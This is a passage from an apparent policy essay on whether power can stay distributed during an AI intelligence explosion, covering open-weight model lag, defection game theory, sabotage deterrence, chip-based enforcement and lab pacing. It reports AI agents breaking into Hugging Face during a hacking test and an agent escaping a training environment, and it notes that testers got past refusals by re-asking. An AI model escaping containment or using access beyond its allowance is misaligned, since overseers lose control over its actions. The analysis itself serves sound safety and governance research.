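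Kokotajlo would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier during an intelligence explosion and at least one of them had a trustworthy AI. But he expects that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than three months, which would drop it from the leading group. Davidson is more hopeful because he thinks defenders can tolerate a longer delay. If he is right, one laboratory that solves alignment could help protect the world from others that don't, and merging every laboratory into a single project would remove that protection.

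### Theft, imitation and cheaper computing

Followers could close the gap at once by stealing the leader's model instead of inventing everything themselves, but the stolen model would go out of date. If capability doubled every two weeks, a model stolen two months ago would be about one-twentieth as capable as the leader's current one.

Followers can also train their own model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation. American companies accuse some Chinese laboratories of doing this, and Buterin writes that he has a hard time taking the label "distillation attackers" seriously. Distillation works only while outsiders can use the leading company's best model. If the company kept that model for its own research, followers could no longer distill it, unless a rule like the one Cotra suggests required the company to sell access to any model it used internally.

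Cheaper computing spreads AI more slowly but more widely. According to *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research institute Epoch AI, models that fit on a consumer graphics card catch up to the frontier within a year. That is quick for most technologies, but in an intelligence explosion, a year's lag would be far too long for power to stay spread out.

None of these routes gives a follower more chips, and chips matter more once AI does the research. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that researchers are spending up to $23,000 a day on AI agents that write code. A company with ten times as many chips as its rival could run roughly ten times as many AI agents doing research, even if both had the same model, so sharing models would not be enough to keep power spread out.

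### Has the acceleration begun?

In late 2026, AI is doing a growing share of AI research, but there is little sign yet that this has put one company well ahead of the others. In May, Epoch AI scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 159 on its index of overall capability, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 156 and Meta's Muse Spark at 155. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year, so the four models were within about four months of one another. The margins of error overlap, so their order is uncertain.

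OpenAI publishes the most detailed figures on how much AI helps its researchers. In September, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern," a system able to do well-defined research tasks under human direction, and that it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. In a November follow-up, OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed, without help, 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they received in October, up from 23 percent in March.

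The agents' success depends heavily on the task. Udinmwen reports that they handled 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models. Fortune (2026) notes that people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours.

*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The laboratory's internal measure of capability was rising at a steady rate. But a month later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*,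 The News International, 2026). Both accounts could be true if research is getting harder and AI's help mostly makes up for it.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. But Anthropic also says that AI can't yet design and build its own successor unaided, and that reaching that point isn't inevitable.

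The slowest part of the work limits how fast research can go, so eight times as much code produces less than eight times as much progress. If AI did half of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go only twice as fast. Shortening the doubling time from six months to two weeks would take a thirteenfold speedup, so people could do no more than about 8 percent of the work they do now. Experiments that need weeks of computing time would also limit the speedup.

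Progress in released models has also been steady. Epoch AI finds that the frontier on its index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. This doesn't rule out an explosion later. While the index rose steadily, the length of tasks that models can complete doubled every few months, and companies may have stronger unreleased models.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

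Power will stay spread out only if people outside the leading companies have AI that isn't far behind, and their main source is open-weight models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have both measured how far these models trail. The machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days between an open model's release and that of the first closed model to reach the same score.

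| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall capability | About 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall capability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 | 6 months overall, 4 months in cybersecurity |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
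| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model | 64 days at release |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best American open model | 175 days at release |

The lag is smallest when an open model is released, then grows by a day each day until a better open model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3. Raschka also warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

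The measured lag also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions and by 8 to 10 months on those with secret questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so public tests probably make open models look better than they are.

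Mozilla's figures suggest that open models might even catch up with closed ones. The length of tasks that open models can do doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But open developers learn partly from closed models, and this gets harder as the gap narrows.

Nathan Lambert thinks the long-run gap between open and closed models depends more on economics than on ability (*My bets on open models, mid-2026*, Interconnects, 2026). Closed companies can improve their models with feedback from millions of paying users, and their revenue pays for the next model. A developer that gives its models away has to find funding elsewhere.

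### Do open weights share power or arm everyone?

The case for open weights is that they make users less dependent on developers. AISI worries about their misuse but also lists benefits. People can run an open model on their own machines without sending data to its developer, adapt it to their work, and rely on it because nobody can change or withdraw it. Researchers also need access to the weights for some kinds of safety work. Mozilla gives the example of a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for Māori, a language with almost no commercial market.

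Open models have also been useful in a real conflict, though a Māori speech model won't restrain a superpower. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Cotra fears a future in which people need Claude to protect themselves from Claude, but Hugging Face didn't need OpenAI's permission to use GLM-5.2.

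Buterin also appeals to fairness. If AI will be as important as the industrial revolution, he thinks it is natural to want all of humanity to share it, rather than let a few people in one country decide who gets first-class access. Kokotajlo, who disagrees with Buterin about much else, accepts that it has become riskier to treat open source as bad.

Critics reply that attackers get the same models, and that no one can take them back. A company that sells access to a closed model can watch for misuse, ban customers and fix weak safeguards. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. Refusals also offer little protection. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused to help with AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. A long simulated attack on a company network cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek's model, compared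 with $85 for the closed models AISI tested alongside it.

In October 2026, for example, Epoch AI reported that researchers had used GLM-5.3, a later open model, to build working attacks on six releases of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each. The researchers worked from security fixes, whose code Firefox's developers publish before most users receive the update. The attacks required only one click from the victim.

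Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a defense that stops one attack can be reused to stop millions. That is true of software that updates itself. Papadatos, of the safety organization SaferAI, answers that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The slow patching described earlier supports Papadatos for most organizations, though a company like Hugging Face has the staff to move quickly.

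This argument dates back to OpenAI's launch in December 2015. Days later, Scott Alexander responded with an essay called *Should AI Be Open?* He granted that if AI improved slowly and was easy to control, sharing it would prevent anyone from using a monopoly to gain too much power. But if AI improved quickly or was hard to control, sharing it would let the most careless developer set the pace for everyone. Ilya Sutskever's January 2016 email about OpenAI becoming less open responded to this essay.

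Nick Bostrom reached a similar view in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He thought openness would make a monopoly less likely but would also narrow the gap between competitors. A leader with rivals close behind may not dare to pause to make its AI safe, as it could with a comfortable lead.

Alexander and Bostrom were mainly concerned with superintelligence, and today's open models are far from that. Their arguments are stronger now that AI has begun to help with its own development. But neither could take into account that in 2026 anyone could download models a few months behind the frontier, and no catastrophe followed.

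Moonshot tried a compromise between full release and no release. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the company had removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement. General programming skill evidently carries over to hacking, and someone with the weights could train the model on the missing material. Removing data might work better in biology, where much of the dangerous knowledge is specialized.

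### What lag would a distributed exit need?

If open models catch up too soon, defenders don't get Toner's adaptation buffer, the time to prepare before a capability spreads. If finding and fixing flaws takes a month, and organizations take their typical three months to install patches for flaws under attack, open models should trail by at least four months.

If the lag is too long, everyone else will be unable to resist the leader. Nobody knows how large an advantage other actors could withstand. If they could hold out against an AI up to four times as capable as their own, the lag could be no longer than the time AI capability takes to double twice.

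If capability doubles every six months, any lag between four and twelve months satisfies both conditions. Most measured lags in cybersecurity fall within that range, near its lower end. If capability doubles every two months, only a lag of exactly four months works. If it doubles every two weeks, the lag would have to be at least four months and at most four weeks, which is impossible. An intelligence explosion would therefore leave no safe lag unless AI shortened the time defenders need by about as much as it shortened the doubling time.

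In biology, allowing time to build defenses already conflicts with keeping power spread out. Fitting buildings with air-cleaning equipment takes many years, and withholding all open models for that long would give their owners an overwhelming lead. It makes more sense to withhold particular abilities, such as help with designing pathogens, and let the rest of the model spread.

A distributed exit could also have different lags for different actors, with several leading companies close enough to check one another and open models some months behind. But Cotra points out that keeping companies level is hard to do and leaves each of them less time for safety work, which is also Bostrom's objection. To get that time back, the companies would have to slow down together.

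No one controls how far open models lag behind the frontier, either. If five companies hold back their best models and a sixth publishes an equally good one, defenders get only the time the sixth company gave them. When Amazon released Ergo 175 days behind the frontier, anyone could already download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was about three months behind.

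## What would stop an actor from defecting when nobody can enforce the rules?

Companies that agree to slow down together each have a reason to cheat, because whoever keeps going gains on the rest. States that agree to limit AI weapons face the same temptation. Defection means breaking such a shared restraint, openly or secretly. Courts can punish it within a country, but in a distributed exit nobody can enforce the rules against the strongest actors, so they need some other reason to keep their word.

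One reason is that they will have to deal with each other again. Suppose two states each earn 3 points a round while both show restraint. If one defects, it earns 5 points in that round, but its rival then stops cooperating and both earn 1 point in every later round. The better choice depends on the discount factor δ, which is the value today of a point that arrives next round:

Cooperate: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

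Defect: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

Cooperation is worth at least as much as defection whenever δ is 0.5 or higher. At 0.9, which describes a fairly patient state, cooperation is worth 30 points and defection 14. Cooperation at these values doesn't require either state to trust the other or obey anyone.

This kind of restraint can last even when inspection is poor. If a state cheats every round and its rival has an 11 percent chance of noticing each time, cheating gains it almost nothing at a discount factor of 0.9. Accidents do more damage. If each round carries a 5 percent chance that one state mistakes an accident for defection and stops cooperating for good, the value of cooperating drops from 30 points to about 24. Punishing for only two rounds would let the agreement survive a single mistake and would still be just enough to make ordinary defection unprofitable.

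### When defection could win everything

The example assumes that there is always a next round. Seth Herd doubts this about AI, because the victims of a successful attack might never be able to retaliate. Suppose, then, that a defector has a chance w of winning permanent control, worth 100 points today, and otherwise faces punishment as before. At a discount factor of 0.9, defection is worth

5 + 9(1 − w) + 100w = 14 + 91w

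This exceeds the 30 points from cooperation once w is above about 18 percent. The threshold depends heavily on the size of the prize.

| Value of permanent control today | Chance of winning above which defection pays |
|---|---|
| 30 points | 76% |
| 50 points | 39% |
| 100 points | 18% |
| 1,000 points | 1.6% |

More patience does little to deter defection, because patient actors also place more value on lasting control. If control is worth about 11 points a round forever, raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 only raises the chance of winning needed to make defection worthwhile from 18 to 20 percent. Mild punishment also stops working. If it lasts only two rounds, defection is worthwhile once the chance of winning passes about 2 percent. A secret project that needs three rounds to succeed would stay hidden to the end 70 percent of the time if the chance of detection were 11 percent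 per round.

A winner-take-all prize is therefore the central difficulty for any agreement without an enforcer. Actors can still choose restraint if their rivals make defection less likely to win, or if racing looks dangerous enough. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) models the second possibility with two blocs that can either keep an agreement or race for dominance. If each bloc values winning 1.5 times as much as the present balance, and defecting first gives it a 75 percent chance of winning, then believing that a race carries about a 10 percent risk of catastrophe could be enough to keep both in the agreement.

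The risk of catastrophe needed to deter defection depends on how much a government values winning. If it values the present balance at 1, winning at 1.5, and both defeat and catastrophe at 0, then a 75 percent chance of winning is worth 1.125. An 11 percent risk of catastrophe lowers that to about 1, so defecting is no better than keeping the present balance. If the government values winning at 3 instead, the risk would have to be about 56 percent to have the same effect.

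Governments would also have to believe the risk is real and care about it. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of their AI rather than fall behind a rival. By comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton thought no one should accept more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

### Punishment without a police force

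In *What Is Law?* (2012), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast model a community with no police, whose members punish wrongdoers together, for example by refusing to trade with them. Members who join a boycott give up trade themselves, so each will join only if others are likely to. They need a shared, public way of telling which acts count as wrong.

Suppose four states could cripple a fifth state's AI project by jointly refusing to sell it chip-making equipment. Each has an independent 70 percent chance of judging a particular act to be a violation, so if each relies on its own judgment, all four will act only 24 percent of the time. If they have agreed to follow the published rulings of one body, they will act together whenever that body finds a violation. The body needs no power of its own, so it would not be a securing actor.

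Vague rules could lead actors to defect. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments in which players contribute money to avoid crossing a catastrophic climate threshold. When they don't know where the threshold lies, contributions collapse, even among players who want to cooperate and understand the stakes. AI developers are in a similar position because nobody knows at what level of capability AI becomes catastrophic.

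Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and governments file in advance what they would do in particular emergencies. Companies could post bonds they would lose if they failed to act. A national authority could run this scheme domestically. Between states, the registry could still show who had promised what, but nobody could force a great power to pay a penalty.

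Some companies already plan for a rival's defection. Mengesha points out that Anthropic's proposals would let a developer lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a dangerous capability threshold without them. This would remove part of the defector's advantage, but it would leave the public exposed to two companies with inadequate safeguards instead of one.

Collective punishment works best against an open breach by an actor that needs the others. It does nothing about a secret project until someone discovers it. An actor that doesn't care about punishment may still need imported chips, so a boycott could stop it even if the threat of one doesn't deter it. But a terrorist group with a downloaded model needs nothing that others could withhold. For accidents, a public ruling is better than leaving each state to its own suspicions, because it can distinguish a company that lost control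 of an AI and reported it from one that hid it.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

A boycott comes too late against an actor that is about to gain permanent dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a deterrent that works earlier, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state makes a bid for AI dominance, they expect its rivals to disable the project before it is finished. Because every state expects this, none should try.

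Hendrycks and colleagues describe increasingly severe actions that states could take against a rival's AI project. Spies first read the developers' messages. Saboteurs may then corrupt training data or make chips fail more often. The next steps are open cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or power supply, then missile strikes, and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think that physical attacks are probably unnecessary and that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) already describes the situation between the superpowers, since AI projects are easy to sabotage and hard to protect. Building a data center deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

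In the game above, sabotage lowers w. If a bid for control would succeed 30 percent of the time without sabotage, rivals would need about a 41 percent chance of stopping it to make restraint the better choice. If it would succeed 90 percent of the time, they would need about an 80 percent chance.

Rivals can stop a project only if they find it. Satellites can detect an enormous data center, but not a better algorithm running inside an ordinary one. Rivals also have little time, since Hendrycks and colleagues calculate that even a tenfold speedup in research would fit a decade of AI development into a year. Rivals who needed six months to discover a project and decide what to do would have missed five years' worth of progress. Hendrycks and colleagues respond that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. AI inspectors might one day examine a project's code on site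 and report whether it complies without revealing its secrets. This would help with known facilities, but not with sites that nobody has declared.

The threat could also start a war by mistake. Training runs are unpredictable even when nothing is wrong, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider useful cover for saboteurs. But a state that mistakes sabotage for bad luck learns nothing about its rivals' resolve, and a state with an ordinary software fault may blame an enemy. If five states each had an independent 5 percent yearly chance of wrongly attacking a harmless project, the chance of at least one such attack in a year would be about 23 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues would reduce the danger by making the escalation ladder common knowledge, separating risky projects from consumer services, and building data centers far from cities. These measures would limit the damage from a mistake,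 but they don't establish how much evidence should justify an attack.

Researchers disagree widely about whether states would attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* puts Hendrycks and colleagues, who think preventive conflict is likely, at one extreme and a group led by Burdette at the other. If Burdette's group is right, war over AI is less likely, but the threat behind MAIM is also less believable.

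MAIM doesn't deter terrorists or reckless leaders, which is why the paper proposing it also recommends keeping AI chips out of their hands. Sabotage could still disable a reckless leader's data center, whether or not the leader feared it. It might even prevent an accident if rivals noticed that a project was losing control of its AI and shut the project down. But once the AI had copied itself elsewhere, wrecking the original data center would achieve little.

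MAIM has no central enforcer, but it is hard to combine with a plan like d/acc. It works only while everyone's AI projects remain vulnerable to sabotage, and Hendrycks and colleagues want formal understandings against fortifying them. Vitalik Buterin, who proposed d/acc, wants computers that nobody can break into. If he succeeded completely, those computers would also protect the most dangerous AI project in the world from its rivals' hackers.

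### Chips that enforce an agreement

States might not need to threaten sabotage if the chips themselves limited what their owners could do. Under one proposal, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), each AI chip would come with a small security processor inside a tamper-resistant case. The processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had been used for, or block forbidden computations. The technology might take several years to develop.

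Aarne and Petrie describe several ways such chips could keep one state from getting too far ahead. A cap on the computing power used to train a model would be fairly easy to check, but models could keep improving under it as algorithms got better. A cap on what models can do would be tighter but would require tests that nobody could cheat. States could also agree to share their leading models.

Another option is a mutual veto, in which each bloc could switch off much of the others' AI computing power. Aarne and Petrie don't expect blocs to use it often, but a state that was falling behind could use the threat to negotiate a slowdown or access to better models. Aarne and Petrie compare the veto to a less explosive form of MAIM. It has the further advantage of being reversible after a false alarm, since the chips can be switched back on.

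Rivals would have to trust the hardware. One solution is for every chip to carry two security processors, one made by each of two blocs, and to lock itself if their outputs differ. Neither bloc could then use a hidden backdoor without the other's help.

Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished chips. If they tested 1 in 1,000, they would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised chips. Secretly training a frontier model would take a great many chips, so sampling offers some protection against it. But stealing a finished model might take only one compromised chip, which would have a 0.1 percent chance of being sampled.

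Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of agreement. Under the first, chips only prove that their owners are following the rules, and if one state cheats, the others retaliate, perhaps by abandoning the rules too. Under the second, the chips enforce the rules, and nobody can change them without the signatures of all or most members. Aarne and Petrie think the first kind would probably be more stable. If the rules were built in, a state that found a secret way around them could race ahead while its rivals' chips stayed restricted, then refuse to sign an update that would lift the restrictions. Under the first kind, rivals could respond as soon as they discovered the breach. Built-in rules would be better if a few hours of cheating were enough to win, which Aarne and Petrie don't currently find plausible.

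Rules built into chips can stop people whom threats don't deter, because the chip blocks a forbidden computation whatever its owner wants. But they cover only chips that have the mechanism, and Aarne and Petrie expect malicious actors to find small amounts of computing power elsewhere. As AI becomes more efficient, those small amounts will do more. Built-in rules could also prevent some accidents by requiring a safety test before a large training run. But if every member has to approve each new rule, the least cautious member decides how strict the rules can be.

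An arrangement like this stays distributed only if no single body, such as a council that votes by majority, can switch off any country's chips.

### Promising not to use an advantage

*Demonstrating Restraint* considers what happens if the balance fails and the United States seems likely to gain overwhelming power through AI. Its rivals might then attack first. The paper examines whether the United States could convince them that it would not use its power to threaten their survival.

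Ordinary promises have two weaknesses. Penalties that seem severe today may seem trivial to a country that AI has made enormously rich and strong. And leaders who are sincere today may change their minds or be replaced.

An actor can't solve this problem by doing something expensive up front to prove its good intentions. Governments often make their statements credible this way, for example by mobilizing troops. But an aggressive country on its way to dominance gains more than a peaceful one from avoiding war in the meantime. It would therefore be willing to spend as much as a peaceful country, wait, and then attack, so its rivals would learn little from the spending.

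A more promising option is for a country to put up a deposit that it loses only if it breaks its word. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could destroy the chips.

Suppose a defector in the repeated game loses a deposit worth 20 points. Defection is then worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above about 40 percent, compared with 18 percent without the deposit. But if permanent control were worth 1,000 points, the same deposit would raise the threshold only from 1.6 to 3.6 percent. A country with overwhelming power might also seize back the chips it had deposited, unless the host destroyed them first.

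The paper's more ambitious idea is to make an attack impossible, for example by building weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. Rivals would have to verify that the known systems had these limits and that no secret systems existed. They would also have to worry about what the AI might invent and whether it would help build a successor without the same limits.

Partial reassurance could still be useful. Rivals won't be certain that AI can bring dominance, that the United States will achieve it first, or that it would want to destroy them. A preventive war would be so dangerous that modest reassurance might be enough to stop them from starting one. They may also need reassurance only until they catch up. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests some less exotic steps, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how American AI systems should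 behave, and giving Congress more say over first strikes.

Promises of restraint do little about secret projects, and they don't bind terrorists. They may be most useful against accidents, because a government that feels less threatened has less reason to treat an ambiguous event as the start of an attack. But they are a poor foundation for a permanent distributed order, because once a country has a decisive advantage, everyone else's safety depends on its goodwill.

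### Can AI companies pace themselves?

These proposals for states have not been put into practice, but the leading American companies have begun to discuss limits among themselves. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

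OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen if one didn't (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That goes too far, since a limit that moves only when a company proves its safeguards work could still slow the company down. But if each company judged its own proof, there would be no limits in practice.

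OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Lower scores mean better predictions. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain about the next fragment of text as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on this measure, and cross each limit only after reaching a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring their AI's behavior.

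Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he published Anthropic's own scores and offered to work on shared measures. But he sees serious drawbacks in using this measure as a limit. It describes a model after pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text. Developers later use reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for good results, to teach it to solve problems and write code. Because the measure ignores that stage, a company could stay under the limit and still make its AI far more capable.

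The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) uses Kaplan's figures to compare two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. They have almost the same pretraining score, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability, a gap about as large as a year of progress on Epoch AI's similar index. Kaplan warns that a cap on pretraining alone would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. The companies also measure perplexity on their own private code, so their scores aren't comparable.

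Other yardsticks have problems too. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would limit the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. Companies would then have a reason to relabel that work as safety research or product development, so Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work toward the limit than leave out work that speeds up AI. Testing the finished models instead isn't simple either. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

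Outside inspectors could make secret cheating harder. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to host evaluators from several independent organizations and give them about as much access as its own risk assessment teams have. They would monitor, among other things, how much of the company's AI research is done by AI and how the company divides its computing power.

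METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was an early attempt at this. Its evaluators saw confidential evidence from inside Anthropic and could freely publish their main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed from the report most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A competitor deciding whether to hold back would therefore have to trust METR on much of the assessment. That could work if every company trusted the same inspectors, much as states could act on one published ruling.

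Companies have already slowed some of their work without an agreement. According to Constantin, OpenAI said it had suspended work on its strongest models in September after one of its agents broke out of a training environment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on the same day that Altman and Brockman published their proposal. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic is delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones.

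A six-week delay is a meaningful sacrifice when the leading companies are within about four months of each other, but it doesn't show that these companies would hold back for a year while a competitor caught up. Such pauses are most useful for preventing accidents, because they give engineers time to fix security and monitoring before the next step. They have no effect on a company that refuses to join or a criminal who uses a model that is already public.

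Pacing could resist secret cheating better when AI progress is slower. Suppose one company keeps going for two months before inspectors notice, while the others stand still. If capability doubles every six months, the cheater's AI becomes about 1.3 times as capable as the others', and the other companies can probably recover. If it doubles every two weeks, the cheater's AI becomes about 20 times as capable. Companies that want a verifiable agreement therefore have good reason to reach one, and to let inspectors in, before AI greatly speeds up its own development.

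## How have security orders without a dominant power fared?

The limits AI companies are discussing are too new to show whether rivals can hold back for long. States offer a better test because for thousands of years they have lived beside rivals they couldn't command.

### Does a balance of power restore itself?

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave the standard hopeful answer in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). No government stands above states, so each has to look after its own survival. If one threatens to dominate, the others have reason to arm themselves, copy its methods or ally against it. Waltz calls this balancing. A balance can result even if nobody intends one, much as buyers and sellers set a market price without planning to. If he is right, fear alone would give a distributed exit some protection against a would-be ruler.

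Most of the evidence for balance-of-power theory came from modern Europe, where neither Louis XIV nor Napoleon managed to dominate the continent for good. "Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History" (Wohlforth et al., 2007) examines eight cases from other times and places, covering more than 2,000 years. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) presents the cases at book length. The cases include the Assyrian Empire, the Greek city-states facing Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India and China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

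Again and again, one state came to dominate its neighbors. In China, for example, the kingdom of Qin conquered its last major rival in 221 BCE, after more than two centuries of war among several kingdoms. Researchers selected these eight cases themselves, so the cases can't provide a reliable failure rate, but they are enough to refute Waltz's claim that domination leads to balance in every era. Nexon (2009) reviewed four books on the subject in *The Balance of Power in the Balance* and also found strong evidence against treating balance as the normal condition.

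Kaufman and colleagues list several reasons why balancing against a leading state can fail. Each state would rather leave the resisting to others. Some join the leader for a share of the spoils. Rulers may not know which rival is the most dangerous, and resisting one may help another. They may also be unable to copy the leader's methods, because the reforms would hurt powerful people at home.

AI would ease one of these problems and worsen another. A company can copy a rival's technique or download an open-weight model without the reorganization that kingdoms needed to copy their rivals. But conquest may strengthen the winner faster. Ancient empires needed officials, roads and years of work to draw strength from a conquered province, whereas captured AI chips could run the winner's models within days.

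As Kaufman and colleagues note, Russia and the United States also joined the European system from its edges and helped contain the states at its center. Chinese AI developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have played a similar role by narrowing the American companies' lead. Newcomers like these can appear only while someone can still afford to catch up.

### Why rivals sometimes tolerate a leader

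Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, compared alliances over the last five centuries. States often united against the strongest land power in Europe, but much less often against the leading sea power. As naval power became more concentrated, coalitions against the leading sea power became fewer and smaller, and more states allied with it than against it. Levy and Thompson explain that sea powers mainly wanted access to markets, not their rivals' territory.

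An AI company that sells its services to the world looks more like a sea power than a land power, in that its customers benefit and have little reason to unite against it. That could be dangerous if the company's AI later became capable of conquest, because the customers might not start to resist until they already depended on the company.

Coalitions against a rising state might form too late. Fiammenghi's *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics* divides a state's rise into three stages. At first, more power makes the state safer, since it can attract allies and deter enemies. Then its power alarms other states, which unite against it. If it grows strong enough to defeat any coalition, the others give up and side with it.

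Balancing can work only after rivals become alarmed by a leader and before it becomes too strong for them to defeat. Suppose they become alarmed when the leader has half their combined strength, and can no longer win once it has twice their combined strength. The leader's relative strength has to double twice in between. That gives the rivals 40 years to organize if each doubling takes 20 years, but only four months if each takes two months. Many governments need longer than four months to negotiate a treaty.

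### When defense looks like attack

In "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis describes how a state that wants only to be safe can make others less secure by protecting itself. The others respond by arming, which makes the first state less secure too. How bad this gets depends on whether attack or defense has the advantage, and on whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

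| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons look alike | The most dangerous case, since even peaceful states have to prepare to attack | States still alarm one another, but all of them can be fairly secure |
| Weapons look different | Peaceful states can identify aggressors, but may still lose to them | The safest case |

Jervis's second condition matters for Buterin's d/acc program because a technology that helps defenders more than attackers can still start an arms race if rivals can't tell what it is for. An air filter falls into the safest case, since no government could mistake it for a weapon. An AI that finds software flaws is harder to place. A country could use it to repair its own power grid or to break into someone else's, and a rival watching the data center from outside couldn't tell which.

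### The Concert of Europe

After they defeated Napoleon in 1815, Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia agreed to meet regularly to manage Europe's disputes. They admitted France in 1818. None of the five could give orders to the others. They relied on a shared understanding that no great power should take territory in Europe without consulting the rest, and that they should not humiliate one another.

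Belgium's revolt against Dutch rule in 1830 tested the arrangement. France might have annexed Belgium, and Britain would probably have fought to prevent that, but the powers negotiated in London instead. France sent troops to drive out the Dutch but withdrew them, and in 1839 the powers guaranteed Belgium's neutrality.

Jervis argued in a later article, "From Balance to Concert" (1985), that such arrangements arise after a great war against a state that sought to dominate. The victors have learned to work together and have recently seen how much harm war does. By that reasoning, AI developers and governments might need a severe shock before they would cooperate as closely, and they might not recover from a shock that severe.

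The great powers avoided war with one another for almost 39 years. By the early 1850s, many of the leaders who remembered Napoleon had died or lost office, and France had a ruler who wanted to revise the settlement. In 1854, Britain and France went to war with Russia over its pressure on the Ottoman Empire. The Crimean War killed hundreds of thousands of people. The powers still held conferences afterward, but these no longer reliably restrained them. When Britain proposed one in July 1914, Germany refused, and the First World War began within days.

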